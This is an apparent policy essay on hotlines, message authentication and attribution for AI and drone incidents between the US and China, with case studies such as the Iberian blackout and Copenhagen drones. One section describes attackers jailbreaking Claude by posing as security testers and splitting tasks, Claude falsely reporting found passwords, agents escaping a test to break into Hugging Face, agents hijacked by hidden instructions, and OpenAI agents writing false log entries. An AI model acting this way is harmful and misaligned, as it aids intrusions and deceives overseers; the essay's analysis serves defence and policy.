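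The American centre is on the fifth floor of the State Department, and its Russian counterpart belongs to the Ministry of Defence. Hammer (2023) reported in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that a handful of officers are on duty in Washington at any time. The American centre has two back-up sites and connects to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable. The two centres test the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

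Most notices follow a format the governments negotiated beforehand. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as essentially preauthorized, because no senior official has to pick up a phone each time. The officers in Washington translate each incoming notice at once and send it to the agencies that need it.

The nuclear risk reduction centres can also send messages that fit no set format. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the military's link to Moscow just as US forces were going on higher alert. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the US centre to tell the Russians about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." A first warning about a stray drone boat would not need to be much longer.

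In 2022 the American centre exchanged about 5,000 notices with its foreign partners combined. About two-fifths concerned New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and US officials told Hammer that they expected Russian notices to fall to less than 10% of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe*, 2026).

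The line is still open, although most of its traffic has ended. A separate 1988 agreement covers missile launches, and by late 2023 both governments had committed to keep using the centres for it. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) still listed launches and cyber incidents among the subjects of the American centre's notices. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep announcing launches (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*). A bill in the 2025–26 Congress, summarized in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, would write the American centre's 24-hour duty into law.

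At first, no treaty would require states to send regular messages over an AI channel. The routine exchanges that Elmgren and Koh recommend would probably need a fixed timetable, or officials could let them lapse whenever relations were bad.

A Chinese link would also need new staff. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists six working languages, and Chinese is not one of them. The centre has experimented with machine translation in case it needs languages that it cannot staff day and night. A fixed format would reduce the work, because the two governments could translate the field names and standard answers in advance. Beijing already exchanges launch notices with Moscow, so it has some experience of the method. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov caution that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above.

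### Lines for cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for formal questions about cybersecurity incidents of national concern. If American officials traced an attack to computers in Russia, they could ask Moscow about it over a line staffed at both ends. The same package provided for two other routes. A link between the two countries' computer emergency response teams would carry technical data, such as suspicious addresses, and a voice line between the White House and the Kremlin would let advisers try to prevent retaliation in a cyber crisis.

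The American centre's cyber traffic has been very light. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's figures show 26 cyber notices from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has its own notification scheme. New START produced more notices than that in an average week. The figures don't show whether governments had little to report or were reluctant to report more, but New START required notices, while the cyber arrangements let each government decide whether to send them.

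The United Nations has set up a much wider and looser arrangement, a directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024 with 92 states (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). By February 2025 it had 116 states and nearly 300 individual contacts (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025). UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* later put the membership at more than 120 states.

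In the first test, in June 2024, the UN's disarmament office emailed the contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It ran another test that December and helped organize a simulation exercise in March 2025. The office has circulated a sample standard message, but governments had not agreed on a standard by the time Dominioni wrote.

Several governments discussed the directory's limits in July 2026, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Argentina said that success would depend less on regular tests than on governments trusting the directory enough to use it when needed. Vanuatu pointed out that the same few officials often have to run several such channels at once. Australia warned against overwhelming the contacts or creating unreasonable expectations of a response (full text in the Permanent Mission of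 Australia to the United Nations' *Australian Statement on Confidence Building Measures*, 2026).

A test that allows 24 hours for a reply does not show that anyone will be available to answer an urgent message. For an urgent warning between Washington and Beijing, the directory would be a poor substitute for a line with officers on duty. It would be more useful to a country that had no such line, found a Chinese company's AI agent in a hospital network and did not know whom to ask about it.

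### CATALINK and the DTL

A crisis can also damage the line itself, as happened at the Pentagon in 2001. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has proposed CATALINK, a hotline for nuclear-armed states that is meant to keep working despite such damage. Its designers favour open-source technology, which governments that distrust each other could inspect for themselves. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that CATALINK's experts take part in briefings for the five recognized nuclear powers on improving their links.

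A link among all these states could help if an incident affected several of them, but Elmgren and Koh would limit an AI line to the United States and China, because more members would require more coordination and bring more competing agendas. Sturdy equipment will not help much if nobody is accustomed to using it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three of the institute's own experts, write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

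The DTL requires 48 hours' notice, which may suit ministers preparing for a difficult conversation but is far too long for a warning. Duty officers on a staffed text line could send the facts immediately, then arrange a call if the ministers still wanted one.

### A sample first message

The message below is about the runaway patrol boat in the South China Sea. It contains only what the boat's operators could know within 15 minutes.

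| Field | Message | What it reveals to China |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 0147, sent at 06:04 UTC | Little by itself |
| What | One unmanned patrol boat, unarmed, not responding to commands | The type of boat, and that its control link can fail |
| Where | 14°20′ N, 116°05′ E, heading west at 18 knots | That the Americans can still track it |
| Since when | 05:52 UTC | That they took 12 minutes to send a warning |
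| Intended? | No. Cause not yet known | That they have no diagnosis, and perhaps that Chinese jamming worked |
| What is being done | Operators are trying to regain control. A crewed US ship is approaching from the east to recover the boat | The position of another ship, and how the Navy recovers lost boats |
| Next update | 06:14 UTC, or sooner if the boat stops | How soon they hope to know more |

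Chinese radar operators could probably see the boat's position and course already, so the Americans would reveal little by sharing those fields. The fifth field is more sensitive because, if a Chinese unit had been jamming the boat, Beijing would learn that the jamming had worked. The Americans might accept that disclosure to prevent a clash.

Even a blank field can reveal something. If the Navy usually wrote "unarmed" but once left it out, Chinese officers would assume the boat had weapons. The "Intended?" field needs a third answer, "not yet known", so that officers don't have to guess. If a government answered "no" before checking and later had to correct itself, its next message would be harder for the other side to believe.

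The update time depends on the boat's speed. At 18 knots, the boat covers three nautical miles in ten minutes. If the Americans promised an update in an hour, the boat could travel 18 nautical miles and reach the warships before the update arrived.

A warning about a software agent would have to reveal more. It would have to list the addresses of the machines the agent had entered and describe the agent in enough detail for Chinese technicians to recognize it. If the message also explained how the agent got in, it could teach Chinese hackers a method that worked on American networks too. The first message could be limited to what the technicians needed to find and block the agent, and technical staff from both countries could discuss the method once both had fixed the weakness.

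Elmgren and Koh suggest that a standard template could draw on existing work, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's common framework for reporting AI incidents and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Officials could use their categories for later reports. The first message should be much shorter, since nobody may know yet whether the incident caused any harm.

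### Forged messages

A forger could use AI to imitate a defence minister on a crisis call and threaten retaliation that nobody had ordered, or describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Kahl's list in the essays with Sisson includes agreed ways to authenticate messages and a promise by each country not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications.

The promise would bind only the two governments. A terrorist group or a third state that wanted a clash would ignore it, so the verification procedures matter more.

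For voice calls, the two sides could exchange sealed lists of paired codes in advance. The person who answers reads out one code, and the caller must reply with the matching code. Both then cross out the pair so that an eavesdropper cannot use it later. A correct reply shows that the caller has the list, regardless of how the voice sounds.

Text allows a stronger check, a cryptographic signature. Each government creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to the other government, preferably by hand. To sign a message, the sender's equipment uses the private key and the text to calculate a string of characters. The recipient's equipment then uses the public key to check that the string matches the text. If someone changes "unarmed" to "armed" on the way, the check fails. The signature must also cover the message's number and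 time, or a forger could record a genuine warning and send it again a month later.

The first Moscow–Washington hotline used paper tape for a similar purpose. Each government used its embassy to give the other the tapes needed to unscramble its messages, so neither had to share its secret ciphers. A dedicated line also helps. Gottemoeller and Zhukov credit the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with giving each side confidence in where messages come from, an assurance that OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach lacked.

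A valid digital signature proves only that someone used the private key to sign the message, not that the message is true. A thief who copied the key could sign anything, and so could malicious software on the signing computer. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping the key in a separate device that two officers have to operate together. A failed signature check does not prove forgery either, since an officer may have loaded last month's key by mistake. The recipient should ask for confirmation by a second route before treating the message as hostile.

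### Message times and machine speeds

The Hugging Face break-in involved 17,600 actions, roughly 150 an hour. The table uses that rate to estimate how many actions an agent could take during the delay on each route. The ten-minute delay for a staffed text line is a guess, and assumes a short form that officers have practised sending.

| Route | Delay | Agent actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed text line | 10 minutes | About 25 |
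| Moscow–Washington hotline in 1967 | Up to 1 hour for a reply | About 150 |
| UN directory, by its test standard | Up to 24 hours | About 3,500 |
| DTL call | 48 hours | About 7,000 |

Some bursts of activity are much faster than the average, and two automated defences responding to each other could be faster still. If each took two seconds to respond, they would make 300 moves between them in ten minutes. A text line could therefore limit the damage from an agent working its way through a power company's network, but a message would reach the people responsible for the automated defences only after the systems had exchanged many moves.

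Transmission takes almost none of the ten minutes. People spend most of the time checking what happened, then writing, translating and reading the message. Software could fill in the time, position and course for an officer to approve. Letting the software send the warning without an officer's approval might save another minute, but every false alarm would then reach Beijing.

Governments could program their automated defences to pause when a signed accident notice arrives. That might be fast enough to interrupt an exchange between machines. But an attacker with one government's private key could then pause the other side's defences just before striking, and neither government is likely to accept that risk. A safer rule would stop the defences from acting outside their own network until a person had read the notice, but still let them block incoming traffic.

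## Finding out who or what caused an incident

A first warning can omit the cause of an incident, but investigators then have to find it. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who ran it, and whether a state ordered the action. Investigators also have to determine whether the incident was an attack or a fault. These four questions need different evidence, and answering one may reveal little about the others.

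| Question | Evidence that helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an attack or a fault? | Readings from the equipment, signs of an intruder | A fault can resemble sabotage, and a careful intruder deletes the signs |
| Which system acted? | Radar tracks, wreckage, software left on a computer, the speed of the activity | Witnesses mistake one object for another, and unrelated attackers use the same software |
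| Who was running it? | Customer accounts, payments, rented servers, radio links | The account or server may belong to another victim |
| Did a state order it? | The instructions, intercepted messages, the choice of targets, the operators' working hours | Without the instructions, investigators can only infer that there was an order |

In the earlier example of a Chinese company's stray agent, the American power company's staff might find the intruder within a day and realize a few days later that it was an AI agent. To learn who was running it, they would need records from the firms whose servers it had used, some of them abroad. Whether Beijing had ordered the intrusion might remain a matter of judgement for years.

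### Orders, overreach, hijacking and malfunction

Even complete records of an AI agent's intrusion might not show who or what caused it, because different causes could leave the same records. Suppose a power company's records show an agent logging in with a stolen password, searching maintenance files and connecting to a control computer. A Chinese officer could have ordered every step. The agent's operator might have asked it only to study the company's public website, and the agent went further. A criminal might have taken control of the agent by hiding instructions in something it read. Or a faulty setting might have let the agent out of a test in which it was supposed to attack a practice network.

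| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who has that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A state ordered the intrusion | The order and the instructions to the agent | The state and whoever ran the agent for it |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The instructions and the agent's recorded reasoning | The operator, perhaps the developer |
| Someone hijacked the agent | The hidden instructions, or logins from unfamiliar places | The operator, the cloud provider |
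| The agent or its test environment malfunctioned | Software settings, and a rerun in which the same thing happens | The developer |

Almost none of this evidence is in the victim's hands, and some of it belongs to the suspect.

Autonomy also removes a clue that investigators have long relied on, the choice of target. A human hacker who spends a month inside a power company's network has chosen to be there, so investigators can infer something about the motive. An autonomous agent may reach the same network only because a password happened to work. It can then act purposefully, and even elaborately, without any person having wanted it to.

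The explanations can also overlap. A government might order an agent to map a rival's network, and the agent might then cut off the power without being ordered to. Giving the agent the same task again may not show what caused the incident, because an AI model can behave differently each time.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. Within about 90 seconds, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost all their power. According to Digital Substation, restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

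People suspected a cyberattack early on. A judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible sabotage the next day, even though the grid operator said it had found no sign of an intrusion.

Explaining what had caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal took far longer. ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, assigned the investigation to a panel of 49 experts, with chairs from two operators that the blackout had not affected. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026, about 11 months after the blackout (WattClarity, *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, 2026).

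The 472-page report described a technical failure with many interacting causes, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected. Euronews (2026) reported that the grid's inability to control excess voltage was a key factor.

The investigators had good conditions for their work because Spain and Portugal are allies, the operators shared their records, and there was no foreign suspect with a reason to hide anything. Some people still blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy, an explanation that the government and some experts rejected. A failure with half a dozen causes is hard to explain to the public on the first evening, and it would be harder to explain to a rival government that suspected an attack.

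The grid operator's early statement about intrusions was useful, but it might not be enough for a government in a crisis, because the Volt Typhoon hackers went unnoticed in some networks for years. Conversely, if investigators had found a foreign agent in the Spanish grid that afternoon, many people would have blamed it for the blackout, although the voltage problems could have caused the same failure on their own.

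### The drones over Denmark

Investigators in Denmark still disagree about how much there was to explain after reports of drones stopped flights at Copenhagen Airport for several hours on the night of 22 September 2025. By the next day, Danish police said "a capable operator" had apparently flown the drones to demonstrate certain abilities (TimesLIVE, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*, 2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident "the most serious attack" on the country's critical infrastructure (Burke and Silk, *Denmark PM*, 2025).

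Frederiksen did not directly accuse any country. *Unidentified drones flew over Copenhagen's airport, prompting worries Russia could be involved* (2025), an Associated Press report published by PBS NewsHour, described concerns that Russia was responsible. Russia denied responsibility, and the police had no suspects. The officials had in effect described the operator's skill and motives before anyone had confirmed that there was a drone.

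A more ordinary explanation was public within three days. DroneXL (2025) reported that a flight school had confirmed its plane was on training flights in the area that evening. By May 2026, police had interviewed the main witness four times and had experts analyse a colleague's phone video. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026) reports that they concluded the large light was the training plane and the small zigzagging object was lens flare, a reflection inside the camera. The witness watched the video again with journalists and agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft. In a later case, airport staff apparently mistook a police helicopter for a drone.

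The police closed their nine-month investigation on 25 June 2026 without identifying any suspects or establishing whether drones had been at the airport (The Straits Times, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). Søren Thomassen, who led the inquiry, said that some witness statements and a few radar echoes remained unexplained (Omni, *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade*, 2026). Police elsewhere in Denmark had not confirmed drones in any of more than 7,000 reports. Thomassen admitted that the police had not made their reservations clear enough at the time (ABC Color, *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto*, 2026).

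The armed forces reached a different conclusion about their own bases. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a summary by the Danish Defence Command, covers nearly 200 reports from military units between 22 September and 6 October. Some of the reported objects were probably not drones, and one might have been a glider. In several other cases, the command concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had been present. At one air base, for example, thermal equipment confirmed what the soldiers had seen. Troops tried jamming and gunfire, but nobody found a drone on the ground.

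According to the summary, the reporting system made the problem worse. Reports rose while the armed forces were sending out extra soldiers to watch the sky, and nobody knew how many drones normally flew over the bases. Until 29 September, units filed reports under the heading "drone incident" even when no one had verified a drone. The command then changed the heading to "report of aerial observation", and from 30 September it assessed how likely each object was to be a drone.

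Even a small timing error could change the finding about what caused an incident. On 28 September, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at an object they thought was a drone. A flight-tracking website had shown a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres some minutes earlier. In June 2026 the command judged it unlikely that the soldiers had fired at a crewed aircraft. But witnesses told the press they had heard shots earlier than the official account said, and the defence minister asked for a review. On 1 October the Danish armed forces accepted the earlier time and said they could not rule out that a civilian plane was passing when the soldiers fired, according to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones*.

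Nobody has publicly established who operated any of the drones in Denmark. Michael Hyldgaard, Denmark's chief of defence, said there was no proof but that the answer could be deduced by putting everything together. He called the incidents part of a "hybrid war" against Denmark and the West, apparently referring to Russia. An opposition politician who had seen the classified version of the report objected that nothing in it justified talk of a hybrid attack. Swissinfo's *Un informe confirma la actividad de drones en Dinamarca en otoño pasado* reports both men's remarks.

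Hyldgaard may be right about the bases. Officials had reasons to be suspicious, including recent cyberattacks on European airports, drones in Polish airspace and a European Union summit in Copenhagen the following week. But that reasoning relies on what Russia was doing elsewhere, and the same context had made a training plane look like an attack.

Who owns a drone also determines which part of a government is in charge. The Defence Command points out that under international law only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so Denmark has to know whose drone it is before calling the flight a violation. Otherwise an unauthorized flight is normally a police matter. An official with access to a hotline would face the same difficulty, having to choose between calling a foreign defence ministry and calling the local police before anyone knows whose drone it is.

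### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had the advantage over the Danish police of knowing which system had acted, because the system was its own. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of the organizations.

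Anthropic's records contained the operators' instructions and Claude's actions, so the company could reconstruct what each had done. The human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back. An operator approved the next step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

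The instructions also showed that the operators had deceived Claude by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The instructions are the most useful part of the record for attribution because they show that people picked the targets and approved the break-ins. A victim who saw only Claude's actions could have taken them for the work of an agent that had strayed from a legitimate security test.

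Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, and Claude sometimes reported finding working passwords when it had not. A log of an agent's reports therefore doesn't prove that the events in it took place.

Tying the operators to a government required other evidence. The November report called them a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining why. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, gave the reasons at a U.S. House hearing on 17 December. The operators had reached Claude through a sophisticated network that hid their location, and technical evidence from that network pointed to the Chinese state. The targets matched China's known targets. The operators also worked during the Chinese workday, stopped for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off.

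Together these clues make a Chinese state link plausible. The technical evidence may be the strongest, but Anthropic has not described it in enough detail for outsiders to judge. Working hours suggest where the attackers live but not who employs them, and a rival who wanted to implicate China could work Chinese office hours. A private hacking firm that hoped to sell its findings to the state might also choose the targets a state would.

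The lunch breaks were visible only because people had to approve the next step. An agent that needed no approval would work through lunch and over the holidays. As agents become more independent, investigators will have fewer human habits to observe.

Outsiders complained mainly about the lack of evidence. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said that Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an attacker's internet address. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticizes the report because other organizations could not check whether they had been victims too. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared such indicators with partners, including other AI companies, but the public could not see them.

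TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that other critics thought Anthropic had understated how much people were involved. These objections show how an honest attribution can fail to persuade people who have to take it on trust, though none shows that the company named the wrong country. Beijing would have had even less reason to accept the company's attribution.

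Anthropic has since warned investigators, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. The Danish police had relied on much the same clue when they inferred a "capable operator". Anthropic also now calls the 2025 operation a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, a weaker phrase than it first used.

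### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

The players in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise had to advise a president when they could answer only the first of the four questions. They knew that the deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles was one of many around the world, but they did not know whether China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else was behind it.

Smith and colleagues ran the game four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. One group had 11 current or former US officials and another had 11 analysts and one official, but all four groups discussed who was responsible. Players in every group wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. Until players knew the culprit, their safest advice included protecting military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots and drones.

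A week into the game, the players learned that AI agents were responsible. All four groups then wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

The players' list of missing capabilities closely resembles the questions in the first table. They had no reliable way to trace an agent to its owner or developer, and no way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, but private AI companies had much of the necessary expertise. The government would also have depended on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

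In the second half of the game, once they knew that China was not responsible, the players asked for a back channel to China on rogue agents, to be set up before any crisis. It might have done more good during the first week, when they could have asked Beijing whether China was also under attack.

The game also made attribution easier than it would probably be in practice. The organizers told the players who the culprit was, and the players could accept the answer. A real president might get a divided intelligence assessment after a week, or an answer from a company with its own reasons to blame someone else.

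### Logs, identifiers and technical indicators

An AI developer's log is the best record of what an agent was asked to do. A cloud provider's records can also show which customer rented the computer, when the agent ran and where its traffic went. If both companies are in the country that owns the agent, the victim's government could use a channel to ask its counterpart to preserve these records.

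An AI developer's logs may point to the wrong customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The developer's log would have listed the key's owner as the customer. In another case, hackers whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used disposable rented servers and broke into firms that run hotel Wi-Fi. Investigators who traced the hackers' traffic would have come first to a hotel supplier.

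Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no log with their developer, and neither does a stolen model run on the thief's own computers. The operator may keep a log, but the operator is also the suspect. If the model runs on a rented server, the cloud provider may have a record of the customer and the traffic, though probably not of the instructions given to the model. A spy agency therefore has good reason to use an open-weight model on its own machines. Logs are more useful for investigating accidents, because a company that has lost control of an agent has usually made no effort to hide the agent's activity.

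Identifiers for AI agents, which would work like vehicle number plates, could shorten the search for the operator. The company hosting an agent would label the agent's outgoing traffic with the developer's name and a number that the developer could match to a customer. A cryptographic signature would prevent others from forging the label. If the stray agent carried this label, the American power company would know on Monday which Chinese company to ask about it, without needing to learn the customer's name.

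Spies would leave the label off their agents, and anyone running a downloaded model could do the same. An agent that had escaped from a test, like those that broke into Hugging Face, might also have got past the equipment that adds the labels. An agent run from a stolen account would carry the account owner's label. Investigators could therefore use a valid label only as a starting point. They would learn very little from a missing one, so governments would have to resist treating every unlabelled agent as a weapon.

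Sharing technical indicators, such as internet addresses, website names and digital fingerprints of malicious files, helps victims find each other. If a power company and a hospital find the same unusual file, they may be dealing with the same intruder, and together they have more evidence than either had alone. A government could send a list of indicators to a rival without saying who it thought was responsible.

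But indicators go out of date, and AI is speeding this up. The suspected Russian group used AI agents to watch for security products that detected its software and, when one did, to rewrite the software until that product no longer recognized it. Shared tools are also weak evidence that the same group is responsible. The operators in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on open-source security software that legitimate testers also use, and anyone can now download programs that automate a similar attack.

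### Months to investigate and minutes to decide

| Case | Time | What investigators could then say |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Up to 2 weeks to detect, 10 days to map | What the operators had done with Claude |
| RAND exercise | 1 week of game time | That AI agents were responsible, because the organizers said so |
| Iberian blackout | More than 5 months for a factual report, about 11 for the causes | That many technical problems had combined |
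| Copenhagen Airport | 9 months | That there might or might not have been drones |

Experts quoted in The Straits Times fear that leaders could have only minutes to decide. None of these investigations could have produced even a preliminary finding that quickly.

AI will speed up some of the work. Anthropic's investigators, like Hugging Face's, used AI to go through an enormous amount of data. Faster analysis would help most where records exist and investigators have them. It would not have produced a better video from Copenhagen Airport, and it cannot give investigators access to instructions stored on a computer in another country's defence ministry.

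Whether someone ordered an incident is often the hardest question for the victim to answer and the easiest for the system's owner, at least when the system belongs to the armed forces. American investigators could spend years on whether a Chinese officer ordered an intrusion, while the officer's superiors might be able to find out with a few phone calls. A government would need longer to find out about a company's agent.

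### Whether a channel should deal with attribution

Elmgren and Koh would keep the question of who or what caused an incident off their civilian channel, which they describe as "not a venue for attribution". The Danish case supports their view. If Denmark had used a hotline on 23 September 2025 to accuse Russia of flying drones over the airport, it would have had no proof, either then or nine months later. By contrast, a message that witnesses had reported lights near the runway would have remained accurate.

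Facts are also easier to send and receive than accusations. An accusation needs approval from senior officials, may reveal how spies obtained the evidence, and invites a denial, after which both sides have to defend their positions. A duty officer can pass on a list of internet addresses without these problems. The panel on the Iberian blackout similarly published the facts first. Its October 2025 report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, was explicitly a factual record that did not allocate responsibility. The analysis of causes came later.

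A government that appears to be under attack wants to know above all whether its rival ordered the attack. The Chinese commander would learn little that radar had not already shown from a message that gave the patrol boat's position, speed and course but did not mention orders. Jiang wants governments to be able to give answers such as "accidental" and "unauthorized" over a military hotline. Those two answers are statements about attribution, and they are the main reason for calling.

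Some technical facts imply who was responsible. If American officials send Beijing an internet address that belongs to a Chinese military unit, they have made an accusation even if they don't call it one. Officials barred from hinting at responsibility might leave out details that would help the other side find the agent.

A workable rule would let each government use the line to speak about its own systems but not to accuse the other. The victim could report what it had observed, ask whether the system belonged to the other side, and ask it to preserve any records. The owner could confirm that the system was its own and say that it had found no order for what happened and was still looking for the cause. Governments would continue to make accusations through embassies or between leaders.

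The message form should also separate observations from judgements, as the Danish armed forces learned to do after a week of "drone incidents". An American officer reporting the stray agent would write "unknown program, active since Monday" in one field and "possibly an AI agent" in another, with an estimated likelihood. If the guess later proved wrong, the officer could correct it without withdrawing the observations.

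## Checking a rival's claim that it was an accident

A government that ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident. When the Americans report that nobody sent their patrol boat toward the Chinese warships, the Chinese commander has to consider whether they would say the same if someone had ordered it to go there.

### How far a message should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the commander a way to think about this:

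P(accident | message) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Before any message arrives, the commander judges the chance that the incident was an accident to be p. The chance that the owner sends the message is a after a real accident and b after a deliberate attack. All the figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

| Situation | p | a | b | Belief in an accident after the message | Belief after silence |
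|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is cheap | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Lying is costly | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Lying is costly, but the two sides are near war | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Lying is costly, but owners often miss their own accidents | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

A rival's message that an incident was an accident helps the commander only if lying would harm an attacker. If most attackers would also claim an accident, the commander's estimate of the probability that it was one rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. If only one attacker in ten would make that claim, the estimate rises to 0.79.

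When sending a message requires a sacrifice, silence also looks worse. If Chinese officers expect honest owners to call, they will read silence as a sign of an attack. But an owner may be silent because it hasn't noticed the incident, as OpenAI was for weeks about its agents' break-ins. The last row allows for this, so silence counts less against the owner, but a message also does less to clear it.

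Even if the probability of an accident is 0.79, there is about a one in five chance that the boat is attacking, and a captain might reasonably fire on an armed boat at those odds. The most useful steps therefore make the boat less dangerous and the explanation more believable.

### Steps that would cost a liar more

A step the owner takes after an incident is good evidence that it was an accident if an attacker would lose more by taking that step than an honest owner would. A payment that costs both the same is weaker evidence, because an attacker may think the attack was worth the money.

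| Step | What it helps to prove | How an attacker could fake it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system at once | The owner does not want it to continue | Stop it after it has done its work | How fast the owner can regain control |
| Giving its location | The owner is not relying on surprise | Reveal one system and hide others | Tracking methods, perhaps nearby forces |
| Giving a means to disable it | The owner is willing to lose it | Supply a code that fails, or sacrifice a decoy | Control codes, or a weakness in similar systems |
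| Sharing logs | What the system received as instructions and what it did | Edit the logs or stage a malfunction | Software, tactics, sensor performance |
| Admitting inspectors | The equipment and records fit the explanation | Prepare the site before they arrive | Designs, staff and unrelated work on the site |
| Paying compensation | The owner accepts responsibility for the damage | Treat the payment as the price of the attack | Little, apart from the admission |

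Only the first three steps could affect what a ship's captain does in the next ten minutes. Logs might take hours to arrive, inspectors weeks and compensation months, so they would mainly affect retaliation and whether the other side believes the next claim.

Stopping the boat is good evidence of an accident if the boat still has something to attack. It is much weaker evidence if the boat's real task was to make the Chinese ships switch on their radars, because the Americans would already have their recordings. Stopping an agent in a power network would be more convincing before it reached the control computers than after a blackout.

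A state that is given a means to disable the system does not have to believe its rival's claim. If the Chinese crew transmits a stop code and the boat stops, the immediate danger is over. The Americans could give each boat its own code, so that revealing one would not endanger the rest, though Chinese engineers might still learn how the receiver works. If a boat's radio had failed, the code would not work, and the Americans would appear to have lied. When the system is software, the tool for disabling it could be a second attack, so an American power company should test a "removal tool" from Beijing on an isolated computer before using it on its own systems.

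The owner of an autonomous system could make its logs harder to edit undetected by committing to them in advance. For example, every ten minutes the US Navy could add a random number to a boat's latest log and run the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. It would send the string to Beijing and keep the log. Changing one letter of the log would produce a completely different string, and nobody could practically work backwards from the string to the log. After an incident, the Americans would release the logs and random numbers for the relevant half hour. Chinese technicians would repeat the calculation and compare the results with the strings they had received. A match would show that nobody had rewritten those logs after the Navy sent the strings.

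A hash would not show that the logs were true or complete. An attacker could plan a fake malfunction and record it as it happened, or steer the boat through a second radio that left no entry in the log. A hash would have preserved the false entries that some of OpenAI's agents made. But to be believed, a false log also has to match the other side's observations. If the Americans claimed to have lost radio contact at 05:52 and Chinese listeners had recorded control signals at 05:58, the log would be evidence against the Americans.

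Paying compensation does not always convince a rival that an incident was an accident. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States apologized, blamed faulty target information and paid for the damage, but China did not accept the explanation.

### The drones over Poland

Poland and its allies had to judge a claim of this kind in September 2025. On the night of 9–10 September, Russia was attacking Ukraine with hundreds of drones when Polish authorities detected 19 violations of Polish airspace. Polish and allied aircraft shot down at least three drones. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that the debris came from Russian drones, probably Gerberas. Russia typically uses these cheap drones as decoys to overload Ukrainian air defences, according to Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors*.

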